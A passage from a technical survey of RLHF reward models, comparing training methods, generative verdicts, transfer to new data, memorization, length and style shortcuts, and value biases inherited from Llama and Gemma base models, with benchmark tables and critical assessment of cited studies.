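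| 400,000 | Frozen base | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned with extra loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen version beat the fine-tuned one by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, but they tied on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning distorted the representation, though a gain on one of two tests supports that only weakly. With more data, the fine-tuned version scored higher on every test.

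With fifty times as many pairs, the frozen version's accuracy on familiar data rose by only 1.6 points. This fits the theory's prediction for a head that can't capture people's preferences from a fixed representation. So for this small model, training on the labels had to change the representation as well as select from it.

### Keeping the output layer

The extra loss is meant to let the representation change while keeping most of what pretraining put there. Yang and colleagues keep the output layer and put the reward head beside it, so that both read the same hidden representations. The total loss is

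loss = (1 − α) × (Bradley-Terry loss) + α × (text-generation loss)

They tried three text-generation losses. Two were versions of the DPO loss, and the third, which worked best with limited data, simply trains the output layer to make the preferred response probable:

text-generation loss = −log σ(β log π(y_preferred | x))

With β set to 0.1, this is almost the ordinary next-token loss multiplied by β. For example, a response of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has β log π = −20, and −log σ(−20) is very close to 20, compared with a usual loss of 200. The term's weight α is only 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear reward head. If fine-tuning changes the representations so much that the output layer can no longer predict text from them, the term grows and counteracts the change.

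The extra loss raised accuracy at every data size in the table. The gain on HHH-Alignment was 6.8 points with 8,000 pairs, 8.4 with 40,000 and 6.4 with 400,000, so it did not shrink steadily as the data grew. The extra loss saved more labels when the base model was Mistral 7B Instruct. With the extra loss and a linear head, training on 40,000 pairs gave a RewardBench score of 78.3, compared with 76.3 for ordinary fine-tuning on 400,000 pairs. Training all the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a larger dataset gave a score of 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same base and data.

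Yang and colleagues motivate the loss by supposing that the reward model is trained against a policy that looks for high-scoring responses, subject to a KL penalty. The best such policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), and substituting it into the objective produces DPO and next-token terms. The final method uses the output layer in place of that policy without ensuring that the two agree, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the loss protects against a real policy.

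It is also unclear that the loss works by preserving what the base model knew. It trains on the preferred responses, so it gives the network a second use of the labels and adapts it to the style of the new data. An informative control would apply the same loss to unrelated text, which could preserve the representation without adding anything about preferences. (Keeping more of the base model may also keep more of its values, which a later section covers.)

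In *GRAM*, a paper mainly about another method, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) repeated both comparisons on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, and the results depended on the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the RewardBench score rose from 74.1 to 77.4 with the extra loss and to 74.9 with some of the weights frozen. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, it fell from 72.8 to 71.2 with the extra loss and to 70.5 with freezing. Staying close to the base model may help only when its representation is already good enough, but two models are too few to establish that.

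### Asking the model for a verdict

In the simplest generative reward model, the developers append "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a response and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. If we compare only the two possible answers, this is very close to a scalar head:

log[P(Yes) / P(No)] = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

where u_Yes and u_No are the output layer's weights for the two tokens. There are two differences from an ordinary scalar head. The direction u_Yes − u_No comes from the base model's training instead of random numbers, and the network computes h after it has read the question.

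Razin and colleagues tested the Yes/No version on the same 2,000 chat pairs. It scored 71.4% on new chat pairs, 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated ones, and 61.6% on math and code. The ordinary explicit reward models scored 75.2%, 66.5% and 62.1%. So the output layer is not what makes implicit reward models sensitive to wording. Those models take their score from the response's own tokens, whereas the Yes/No version uses the same token for every response and can respond to meaning as a scalar head can. The ready-made direction gave no clear advantage in chat. After training on math, it scored lower than the scalar head on the RewardBench math pairs (91.8% against 98.8%) but higher on chat and code (56.3% against 50.5%).

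Wang and colleagues showed the model both responses at once and trained it to output "A" if the first was better and "B" if the second was. They swapped the order and averaged the two results to cancel any preference for one position. They compared this method with a scalar head trained on the same labels.

| Base model and method | New Unified-Feedback pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
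| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, scalar head | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, A/B verdict | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, GRAM | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scalar head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, A/B verdict | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The plain A/B model was 2.5 to 3 points worse than the scalar head on familiar data but about 6 points better on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scalar head overfits more easily, while the longer and more varied input makes the generative model's task harder and so encourages generalization. The A/B model may also benefit from comparing the responses directly. A scalar head scores each response separately, so it can't identify the one line in which two programs differ. The Yes/No model also scores one response at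 a time, and it had no such advantage over a scalar head. This is only weak evidence that direct comparison helps, because the two experiments used different data.

GRAM adds two things to the A/B model. One is label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain. If d is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong letters, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(d) + 0.1d

The first term has the Bradley-Terry form, and the second penalizes large gaps. The loss is lowest at d = log 9, about 2.2, where the model gives the preferred response a 90% probability of winning, so training no longer pushes that probability toward 100%. Smoothing alone added less than a point on RewardBench.

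The other addition is a training stage before the model sees any labels, in which it learns to write both responses to a prompt. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 labeled pairs of summaries. A model that skipped the first stage was 56.5% accurate. Training first on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of general responses raised accuracy to 71.6%, or to 67.4% if those pairs contained no summaries. Training first on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of summaries raised it to 74.7%.

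The preference model pretraining described earlier had a similar effect, but it used public votes and edits, which reflect judgments of quality. GRAM's first stage uses no such judgments, so it is clearer evidence that learning to model responses makes later labels more useful.

Data can still matter more than method. Yang and colleagues' baseline reward model, built on Llama 3 8B Instruct with an ordinary scalar head, scored 84.7 on RewardBench, over 10 points more than Wang and colleagues' scalar head. The baseline used a larger preference dataset and a slightly older Llama. GRAM also improved with more labeled data, reaching 91.6.

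### What a written judgment could add

In both experiments with generative reward models, the model gives its verdict as a single token, so neither experiment tests what happens when a model explains its judgment first. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which written reasoning improved accuracy, as well as newer reward models that reason at length before deciding.

Letting the model write before it scores a response should help. A scalar head reads one vector, which the network computes in a fixed number of layers. If the base model needs several steps to find an error, that vector may not contain the result. When the model writes, each new token becomes input for the next, so the model can store an intermediate result and build on it.

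A written judgment could help with the tidy but broken program from the earlier example. A base model may not be able to tell from one reading that the program's output is wrong, but it may find the error by tracing the program line by line on a difficult input. A written judgment can also state a standard that matters for the prompt, such as a word limit, and check the response against it. Training on the labels then has to select how the model uses its abilities, as well as a direction in its representation.

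Having a reward model write out its reasoning doesn't change which choices the labels favor. Training that checks only the final verdict favors any reasoning that leads to the labeler's choice. Because labelers preferred tidy programs, a reward model could learn to write convincing reasons for choosing them. And if the base model can't trace the code, asking for an explanation won't give it that ability.

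### The cost of a score

These comparisons use the same base model and labels, but the amount of computation per score differs. An explicit reward model reads the prompt and response once. An implicit one needs a second pass through the reference model. To score a new response against a fixed reference response, the A/B model reads the prompt and both responses, in both orders. If the prompt and the responses are equally long, that is about three times as much text as a scalar head reads. Its score also depends on which reference response the developers choose.

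A fair comparison would give the scalar head a larger base model, so that both methods use the same amount of computation. The results of Wang and colleagues come close to this. With a 3-billion-parameter base, the A/B model scored 78.8 on RewardBench, while the scalar head with an 8-billion-parameter base scored 74.1. The A/B model processes three times as much text, but its base is less than half the size, so the two use roughly the same computation. Extra computation therefore probably doesn't explain the A/B model's advantage on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, the scalar head with the larger base was still ahead, 69.3% to 65.3%.

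Written judgments take much more computation than scalar scores. A 300-token explanation requires 300 further sequential steps, and sampling several explanations and combining their verdicts adds more. With the same computation, developers could run a much larger scalar-head model or an ensemble of separately pretrained ones, so written judgments would have to outperform those alternatives.

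## Experiments that change the responses being scored

A reward model can do well on a test because the test resembles its training data. To find out how much this matters, researchers have tested reward models on data unlike the ranked pairs they were trained on, using new labelers, new subjects, another model's responses, other languages, and requests that no earlier benchmark contained. Accuracy usually falls but stays above chance. Researchers disagree about why it stays above chance, since a reward model that had learned only to favor long and compliant answers would also pass many of these tests.

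### New labelers and new subjects

The mildest change is to replace the labelers while keeping the same kinds of prompts and responses. Ouyang and colleagues did this in their cross-validation test, training reward models on four groups of labelers at a time and testing them on a fifth. Accuracy was only 2.8 points lower on unfamiliar labelers than on familiar ones, so the models evidently hadn't just fitted individual quirks. But these labelers had all passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room, so we can't infer how well the models would predict people with very different tastes.

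When Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit reward models on news articles, they changed the kind of summaries being scored as well as the subject. The news summaries came from a model trained on news and averaged 300 characters, while the supervised Reddit model's summaries of news articles averaged 127. The larger reward model was 4.3 points less accurate on news than on Reddit summaries from a small supervised model, but labelers also agreed with one another 1.7 points less often on news. Relative to labeler agreement, the reward model's accuracy fell by about 2.6 points, which is not much more than the margin of error.

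### Responses from another model

Developers often want to reuse a reward model with a policy whose responses nobody has ranked. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on responses from GLM, a family of Chinese language models, then used the reward models to pick the best of N responses from one GLM model and from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. They checked whether the chosen answers were correct on two sets of math problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of programming tasks.

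With both policies, choosing from more responses usually led to better answers, though not always in science and programming, and larger reward models did better. A reward model that chose at random would gain nothing from having more responses, so these reward models had learned something that also applied to Llama's responses. Correctness is narrower than preference, so the result doesn't establish how well such transfer works for chat.

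Hou and colleagues also trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The step labels covered only math. To produce them, the researchers had a model complete the solution from each step many times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. On math, these reward models usually beat ones trained only on final answers, with either policy. Changing the subject caused more problems in this study than changing the policy. The 9-billion-parameter process reward model did better than its final-answer counterpart on programming but worse on science, while the 32-billion-parameter version did the reverse.

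The same researchers found that, for a fixed amount of math training data, including more questions helped more than including extra solutions to the same questions. The coverage analysis suggests that this is because forty solutions to one problem probably differ from one another in fewer ways than solutions to many problems do.

### Translated text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on the Reddit summaries, which were similar to its English training data. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

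| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the posts. With both translated, the reward model still kept nearly two thirds of its margin over chance. Razin and colleagues found a somewhat larger drop when they translated chat responses.

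Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When the summaries were translated, the reward model's accuracy fell more than its confidence. LeVine and colleagues saw the same pattern when they randomly inserted, deleted or replaced a moderate share of the words in the summaries. Confidence fell far enough to match accuracy only when the summaries were nearly nonsense. So a reward model may be most overconfident about responses that are only somewhat unfamiliar.

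LeVine and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on many languages gave the base model a shared representation, so that a score learned in English carries over to other languages. The experiment doesn't test this. The score could also carry over because translation preserves names, numbers and relative length, and because the three languages share many words with English. Translation errors could also explain some of the lost accuracy. A better test would compare base models pretrained with and without the target language, and include a language in another script.

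They also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, using the quantity

S = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two summaries' rewards. S is high when both rewards are low. Given one pair with a translated summary and post and one in English, S was higher for the translated pair 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt, so nothing in training guarantees that unfamiliar text will score low. Another reward model with the same accuracy might give no such warning.

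### Requests no benchmark had used

Many benchmarks reuse prompts from older tests, which may have leaked into training data. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, checked them for overlap with twenty common tests, and paired them with responses from 20 models. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

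Part of that drop is due to a harder format rather than unfamiliar prompts, because most of RewardBench 2 has one good response among four instead of one among two. A reward model that orders 94% of pairs correctly would pick the good response from four 83% of the time if its three comparisons were independent. Errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, so the format probably lowers scores by less than that, but it could explain up to about half of the drop. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks correlated less for other developers' reward models than for their own, a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

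| Reward model | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Math | Precise instructions | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' own (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | 86.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

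These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. The differences between subjects are more informative than the averages. In the Focus subset, the bad responses answer a slightly altered version of the request, and the best reward models almost always reject them. In the precise-instructions subset, each request includes a condition that a program can check, such as not using the letter "u", and only one of the four responses meets it. A reward model built on a 70-billion-parameter base got only 41.9% on this subset, where guessing gets 25%. Reward models seem to detect what a response is about much better than whether it does exactly what the prompt asked.

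### Whether a reward model can outdo its labels

A more ambitious hope is that a reward model could be more accurate than its training labels, because the base model already represents things that labelers miss. Random mistakes are easier to overcome, since different labelers make them on different pairs. A model fitted to all the labels can therefore agree with the majority more often than a typical labeler does.

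Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check of reward models against the labelers they learned from, because the researchers, whose judgment defined the task, also judged some of the Reddit comparisons. A single labeler agreed with a researcher 77.7% of the time, and the pooled judgment of several labelers agreed 84.4% of the time. The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed 78.0% of the time and the one with 1.3 billion agreed 72.2% of the time, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. The larger model thus roughly matched a single labeler and probably fell short of a small group of them.

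Correcting mistakes that labelers share is harder, and testing for it requires an answer key more accurate than the labels. In easy-to-hard experiments, researchers train a model on problems that people can check and test it on more difficult ones. In weak-to-strong experiments, a larger model trains on a smaller model's labels, and researchers test it against reliable labels. If the weak labels are 65% accurate, and the larger model reaches 70% after training on them but would have reached 80% with correct labels, it has recovered a third of the gap. Even that gain would be ambiguous, since a model can beat its labels by failing to reproduce their random errors. Showing that the base model's knowledge was responsible would require finding the gain on pairs where the weak labels are predictably wrong.

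Hou and colleagues' process reward models had step-level labels only for math, so their use in science and programming partly tests how they score beyond the labels. If training on those labels had selected a general concept of valid reasoning, the benefit should have carried over to both fields, but it didn't do so reliably.

### What reward models memorize

The rival explanation for good test results is that reward models rely on shortcuts, surface features that go along with the labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, approached this by asking which pairs a reward model gets right only if it has trained on them. For each pair they estimated

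M = E[p | pair in training] − E[p | pair held out], with p = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where E is an average over training runs. M is a difference in probability and not in accuracy. If p averages 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.55 without it, M is 0.40, although the reward model orders the pair correctly either way.

For each of two datasets, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 models and held out from the other five. They held out all of a user's pairs together, so a reward model couldn't learn that user's tastes from other conversations. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated responses from 21 language models. The part of Community Alignment they used has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, and all its responses come from a single Llama model.

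To see what made a pair easy or hard, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each response, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They added information about the users and the models that wrote the responses. A small neural network then predicted each average from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution to the prediction, and only the relative sizes matter.

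| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community, in training | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

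Length and complexity mattered about twice as much for held-out pairs as for pairs in training. The reward models tended to get a pair right without training on it when people had chosen the longer or more complex response, but often had to memorize the pair when people had chosen the simpler one. They also got pairs right without training on them when the chosen response did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases where people preferred a refusal, as well as the rare cases in PRISM where someone preferred a response that wasn't in English.

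In PRISM, the strongest influence on a response's score was which language model wrote it. The reward models' input did not name the language model, but each one has a recognizable style. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking. When a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular model to one from a popular model, the probability the reward models gave to that choice fell moderately for training pairs and sharply for held-out pairs.

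Judging a response by which model seems to have written it can improve accuracy, because better models write better responses on average. But it doesn't help in reinforcement learning, which is what developers train reward models for, because all the responses being compared come from the same policy. Part of the accuracy measured on responses from 21 models would therefore disappear there.

The effect of user traits in Community Alignment came mostly from people with at most a secondary education. Their prompts didn't differ noticeably from other people's in topic or quality of English, but nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models seem to have learned a pattern created by how the researchers collected the data.

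Verhoeven and colleagues are most critical of the result for strength of preference. They argue that a good reward model would learn general rules for clear cases and memorize difficult ones, but these models memorized clear cases most. I put less weight on this finding because two features of the setup could produce it.

In PRISM, the training loss included how strongly the user preferred one response over the other, to widen the gap between their scores when the preference was clear. In Community Alignment, the researchers estimated preference strength from how often different users chose the same response to a shared prompt. When users disagree about the same two responses, a reward model can't give both labels a high probability, so it can't memorize such pairs however long it trains.

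The shortcuts appear to use properties that the base model represented before any preference training. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for interpretable features in the differences between the original Llama model's representations of the two responses in each pair. In PRISM, long, neutral and fully compliant chosen responses characterized the pairs that were easy with or without training. Very brief chosen responses, some of a single word, characterized pairs that were easy only after training. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they had to add a classifier to the method to get distinct features.

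The study has other limits. The base model was Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion parameters, and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) changed the equivalent of 2% of its weights. Earlier work suggests that models trained this way memorize less than fully fine-tuned ones. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although held-out accuracy peaked after one, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A reduced check on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but the researchers caution against extending the results to models above 10 billion parameters. Each held-out estimate rests on only five runs, and the feature analysis finds associations, not causes. Length and complexity alone explained almost none of the variation in PRISM, which is hard to reconcile with their large contribution alongside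 other features.

### Tests that set a shortcut against quality

People often like longer answers, so some reliance on length is correct. The memorization study can't show how much is too much, and neither can most of the transfer tests, because a reward model can still use length, formatting and tone when the labelers, subject or language changes. To separate understanding from reliance on a shortcut, a test needs pairs in which the surface feature favors the worse response, and preferably human judgments of the same pairs.

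Stiennon and colleagues used a similar design in 2020. They asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other labelers and the reward models compare the versions. They also built pairs by hand. The table shows how often the labelers and the reward models favored the better version.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
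| Edited, now longer | Original | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Edited, now shorter | Original | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Post's title | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% | – |
| Post's title | The same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Summary of an embarrassing story | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% | – |

People also recognized an improvement 12 points less often when it shortened the summary, but the difference was 23 points for both reward models. The reward models therefore relied too much on length in this experiment. A base model five times as large gave better scores overall but did not reduce this overreliance.

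The last two rows show that making the reward model larger can help with one shortcut and not with another. Many of the Reddit posts ask for advice, so a closing question often belongs in the summary. It doesn't belong in summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, yet the smaller reward model usually scored the version with the question higher. The larger one usually got this right, but was much worse at rejecting a title that someone had pasted in twice.

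However, shortcuts this simple can't explain most of the accuracy on ordinary Reddit pairs. Choosing the longer summary matched labelers 54.4% of the time, and ranking by how much a summary copied from the post matched them 58.0% of the time, while the larger reward model reached 70.8%. The reward model also succeeded at rejecting summaries with the participants' roles reversed, which length and copying can't explain because these summaries have nearly the same words and length as the originals. The model evidently responded to meaning but gave too much weight to length. Reddit is a favorable case, because the researchers had limited the influence of length by keeping only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

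### Scores that neglect the prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses to the same prompt, never one response across different prompts, so a score that depends on the response alone can fit many of the labels. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that this leads reward models to neglect the prompt and generalize poorly. They split the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. They then use the prompt-free part to prioritize training pairs, and report that this improves both the reward model's generalization and the alignment of the resulting policy.

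An experiment by LeVine and colleagues supports the diagnosis. When they replaced the posts with random words, the reward model's accuracy fell less than they expected. A summary's faithfulness can't be assessed without the original post, so the remaining accuracy must have come from features of the summaries themselves, such as fluency.

But Stiennon and colleagues' reward models almost always scored a post's own title above the title of another post in the same forum, which would have been nearly impossible without using the post. The two results are compatible because a reward model needs the prompt to recognize an off-topic response, but can often pick the better of two on-topic responses without it. In most preference pairs both responses are on topic, so training does little to teach the model to check the details of the prompt. Reward models likewise score high on Focus in RewardBench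 2 and low on precise instructions.

### Giving less weight to shortcut-prone pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, try to reduce shortcuts during training. They use simple rules to rewrite each chosen response so that its content stays the same but its formatting, wordiness or tone becomes plainer. If the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses changes a lot after the rewrite, the reward model was probably relying on the surface, and the pair gets less weight:

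weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty if the rewritten response scores below the rejected one. If a rewrite reduces the gap from 1.2 to 0.7, s is 0.5, and the pair counts half as much as usual in that step.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, the method raised the smaller model's score from 63.5 to 66.1 but barely changed the larger one's, from 67.9 to 68.0. Overall scores on RM-Bench rose more, from 69.0 to 73.1 for the smaller model and from 72.2 to 74.2 for the larger.

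When s was computed only once, before training, the smaller model's RM-Bench score fell to 66.4, below its score without any reweighting. At that stage the reward model hasn't yet learned from the labels which features to use, so its sensitivity to a rewrite poorly predicts the shortcuts it will later rely on. The base model may represent length and formatting from the start, but training on the labels determines how much they affect the reward model's scores.

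The method rewrites only chosen responses, so it can miss a shortcut that comes from the rejected one. A rule-based rewrite may also remove useful content or leave the surface cue in place.

The results on RM-Bench's Hard pairs are the most revealing, because superficial cues there are unreliable or misleading. With ordinary training, the smaller reward model got 41.3% of these pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reweighting raised its score to 50.0% and the larger model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. On the Easy pairs, both models scored between 90% and 92% with either method. Reweighting stopped superficial cues from systematically misleading the smaller model, but that model still couldn't reliably recognize the better response in Hard pairs.

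## Inspection: values and tastes carried over from the base model

Accuracy tests cover only questions where one response is better than another, but reward models also have to score responses to questions with no right answer. Researchers have studied what reward models favor in such cases by looking at which answers get the highest and lowest scores, and by breaking scores down into the text properties that raise or lower them. The clearest result so far is that reward models built on different base models favor different values, sometimes even after training on the same preference pairs.

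### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called exhaustive token search. The researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Sorting the scores identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which a sample of responses could miss.

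Of the ten reward models examined from the RewardBench leaderboard, six were built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. Two of the ten were trained by the same developer on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity" and other spellings of "love", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of code, but the second-lowest was "homosexuals".

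*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models by their rankings because their scores are on different scales. For each of the 45 pairs of models, it computes Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that both models order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. It then tests whether models with the same base agree more, and reports that the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in these correlations.

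The base model may not be responsible for all of that 27%. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion, so family and size largely coincide. When Christian and colleagues added developer, size and closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, leaderboard position explained most of the agreement, and the effect of the base model was no longer significant at the 5% level. But a better base model also raises a reward model's position, so controlling for position may remove some of the base model's effect. Ten models are too few to determine how much of the 27% comes from the base model.

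Reward models from both families shared some tastes. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with visitors to the website EloEverything, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for the visitors and 5,913th for the reward models, and "Black people" was about 203rd for the visitors and 6,591st for the reward models.

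The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures, but it's hard to explain a gap of over 6,000 places out of about 7,500 that way. The researchers suspect the gap comes from the preference data, where words for minority groups often appear in harmful responses that labelers rejected. Reward models from both families have this problem, so we can't tell by comparing families whether it comes from the labels or from text that all the base models learned from.

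### Agency and communion

To measure the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words about individual goals, or agency ("success", "skills"), and words about relationships, or communion ("friends", "family"). They gave the same ten reward models 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

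When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out the simpler explanation that each family scores a certain type of word highly whatever the question.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ranks in both families followed bell curves, a rank drawn at random from the family that favors a type of word would be better than one from the other family about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a good deal. The preferences are also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.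 The Gemma-based models averaged five words of communion and none of agency.

A second dictionary, based on five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models favored words of authority and fairness, while Gemma-based ones favored words of care, loyalty and sanctity. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, so they may reflect how each family scores the words rather than what it treats as good.

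The 54 prompts are all rewordings of two questions, and there are only ten reward models, several from the same developers. The prompts show that the result doesn't depend on exact wording, but they add little evidence about other reward models or other questions.

### The same split before preference training

If these preferences come from the base models, they should be visible before any reward model training. Christian and colleagues computed the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the same prompts. In the instruction-tuned versions, Llama ranked words of agency higher and Gemma ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions showed the same split, so instruction tuning can't be its only source.

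They also searched the whole vocabulary for the largest differences between the two language models. As in an implicit reward model, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as a reward, here one that would turn Gemma into Llama under a KL penalty. But the raw ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the token's average probability under the two models:

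score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. They call this the mixture-weighted log-ratio. The table works it out for three answers with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Love | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

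The raw log-ratio ranks the piece of code far above "Freedom", though neither model would give the code as an answer. The weighted score ranks "Freedom" first and scores the code near zero.

Of the 85,517 tokens shared by the instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. The lowest were the asterisks that begin bold text, at −0.51, and "Love", at −0.39. The two words were therefore among the largest differences between the models' answers to this prompt, even though the search didn't use the dictionary. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words of authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

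"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, across sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with size, which Christian and colleagues take as a sign that the bias is stronger in larger models. But larger models may instead be more confident in their top answer, which would also increase the weighted score because it depends on confidence as well as direction.

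### How much preference data it takes

The public reward models differ in training data and method as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from a Skywork collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They repeated the exhaustive search every 1,000 training steps.

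In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next three. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. Both models moved toward the middle, with the Gemma-based model ranking words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based model ranking "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

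More data helped, and the collection the pairs came from mattered little. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma seemed to take about 100,000 pairs. Every run made two passes through its data, so runs with more pairs also trained for more steps, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more training. Each condition also has only one trained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing the fine-tuning seed alone changes which responses a reward model prefers, so 100,000 is a rough indication for this pair of base models and these two values.

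A reward model built on a third base model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other models didn't shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. A gap also remained after training on 106,000 Unified-Feedback pairs.

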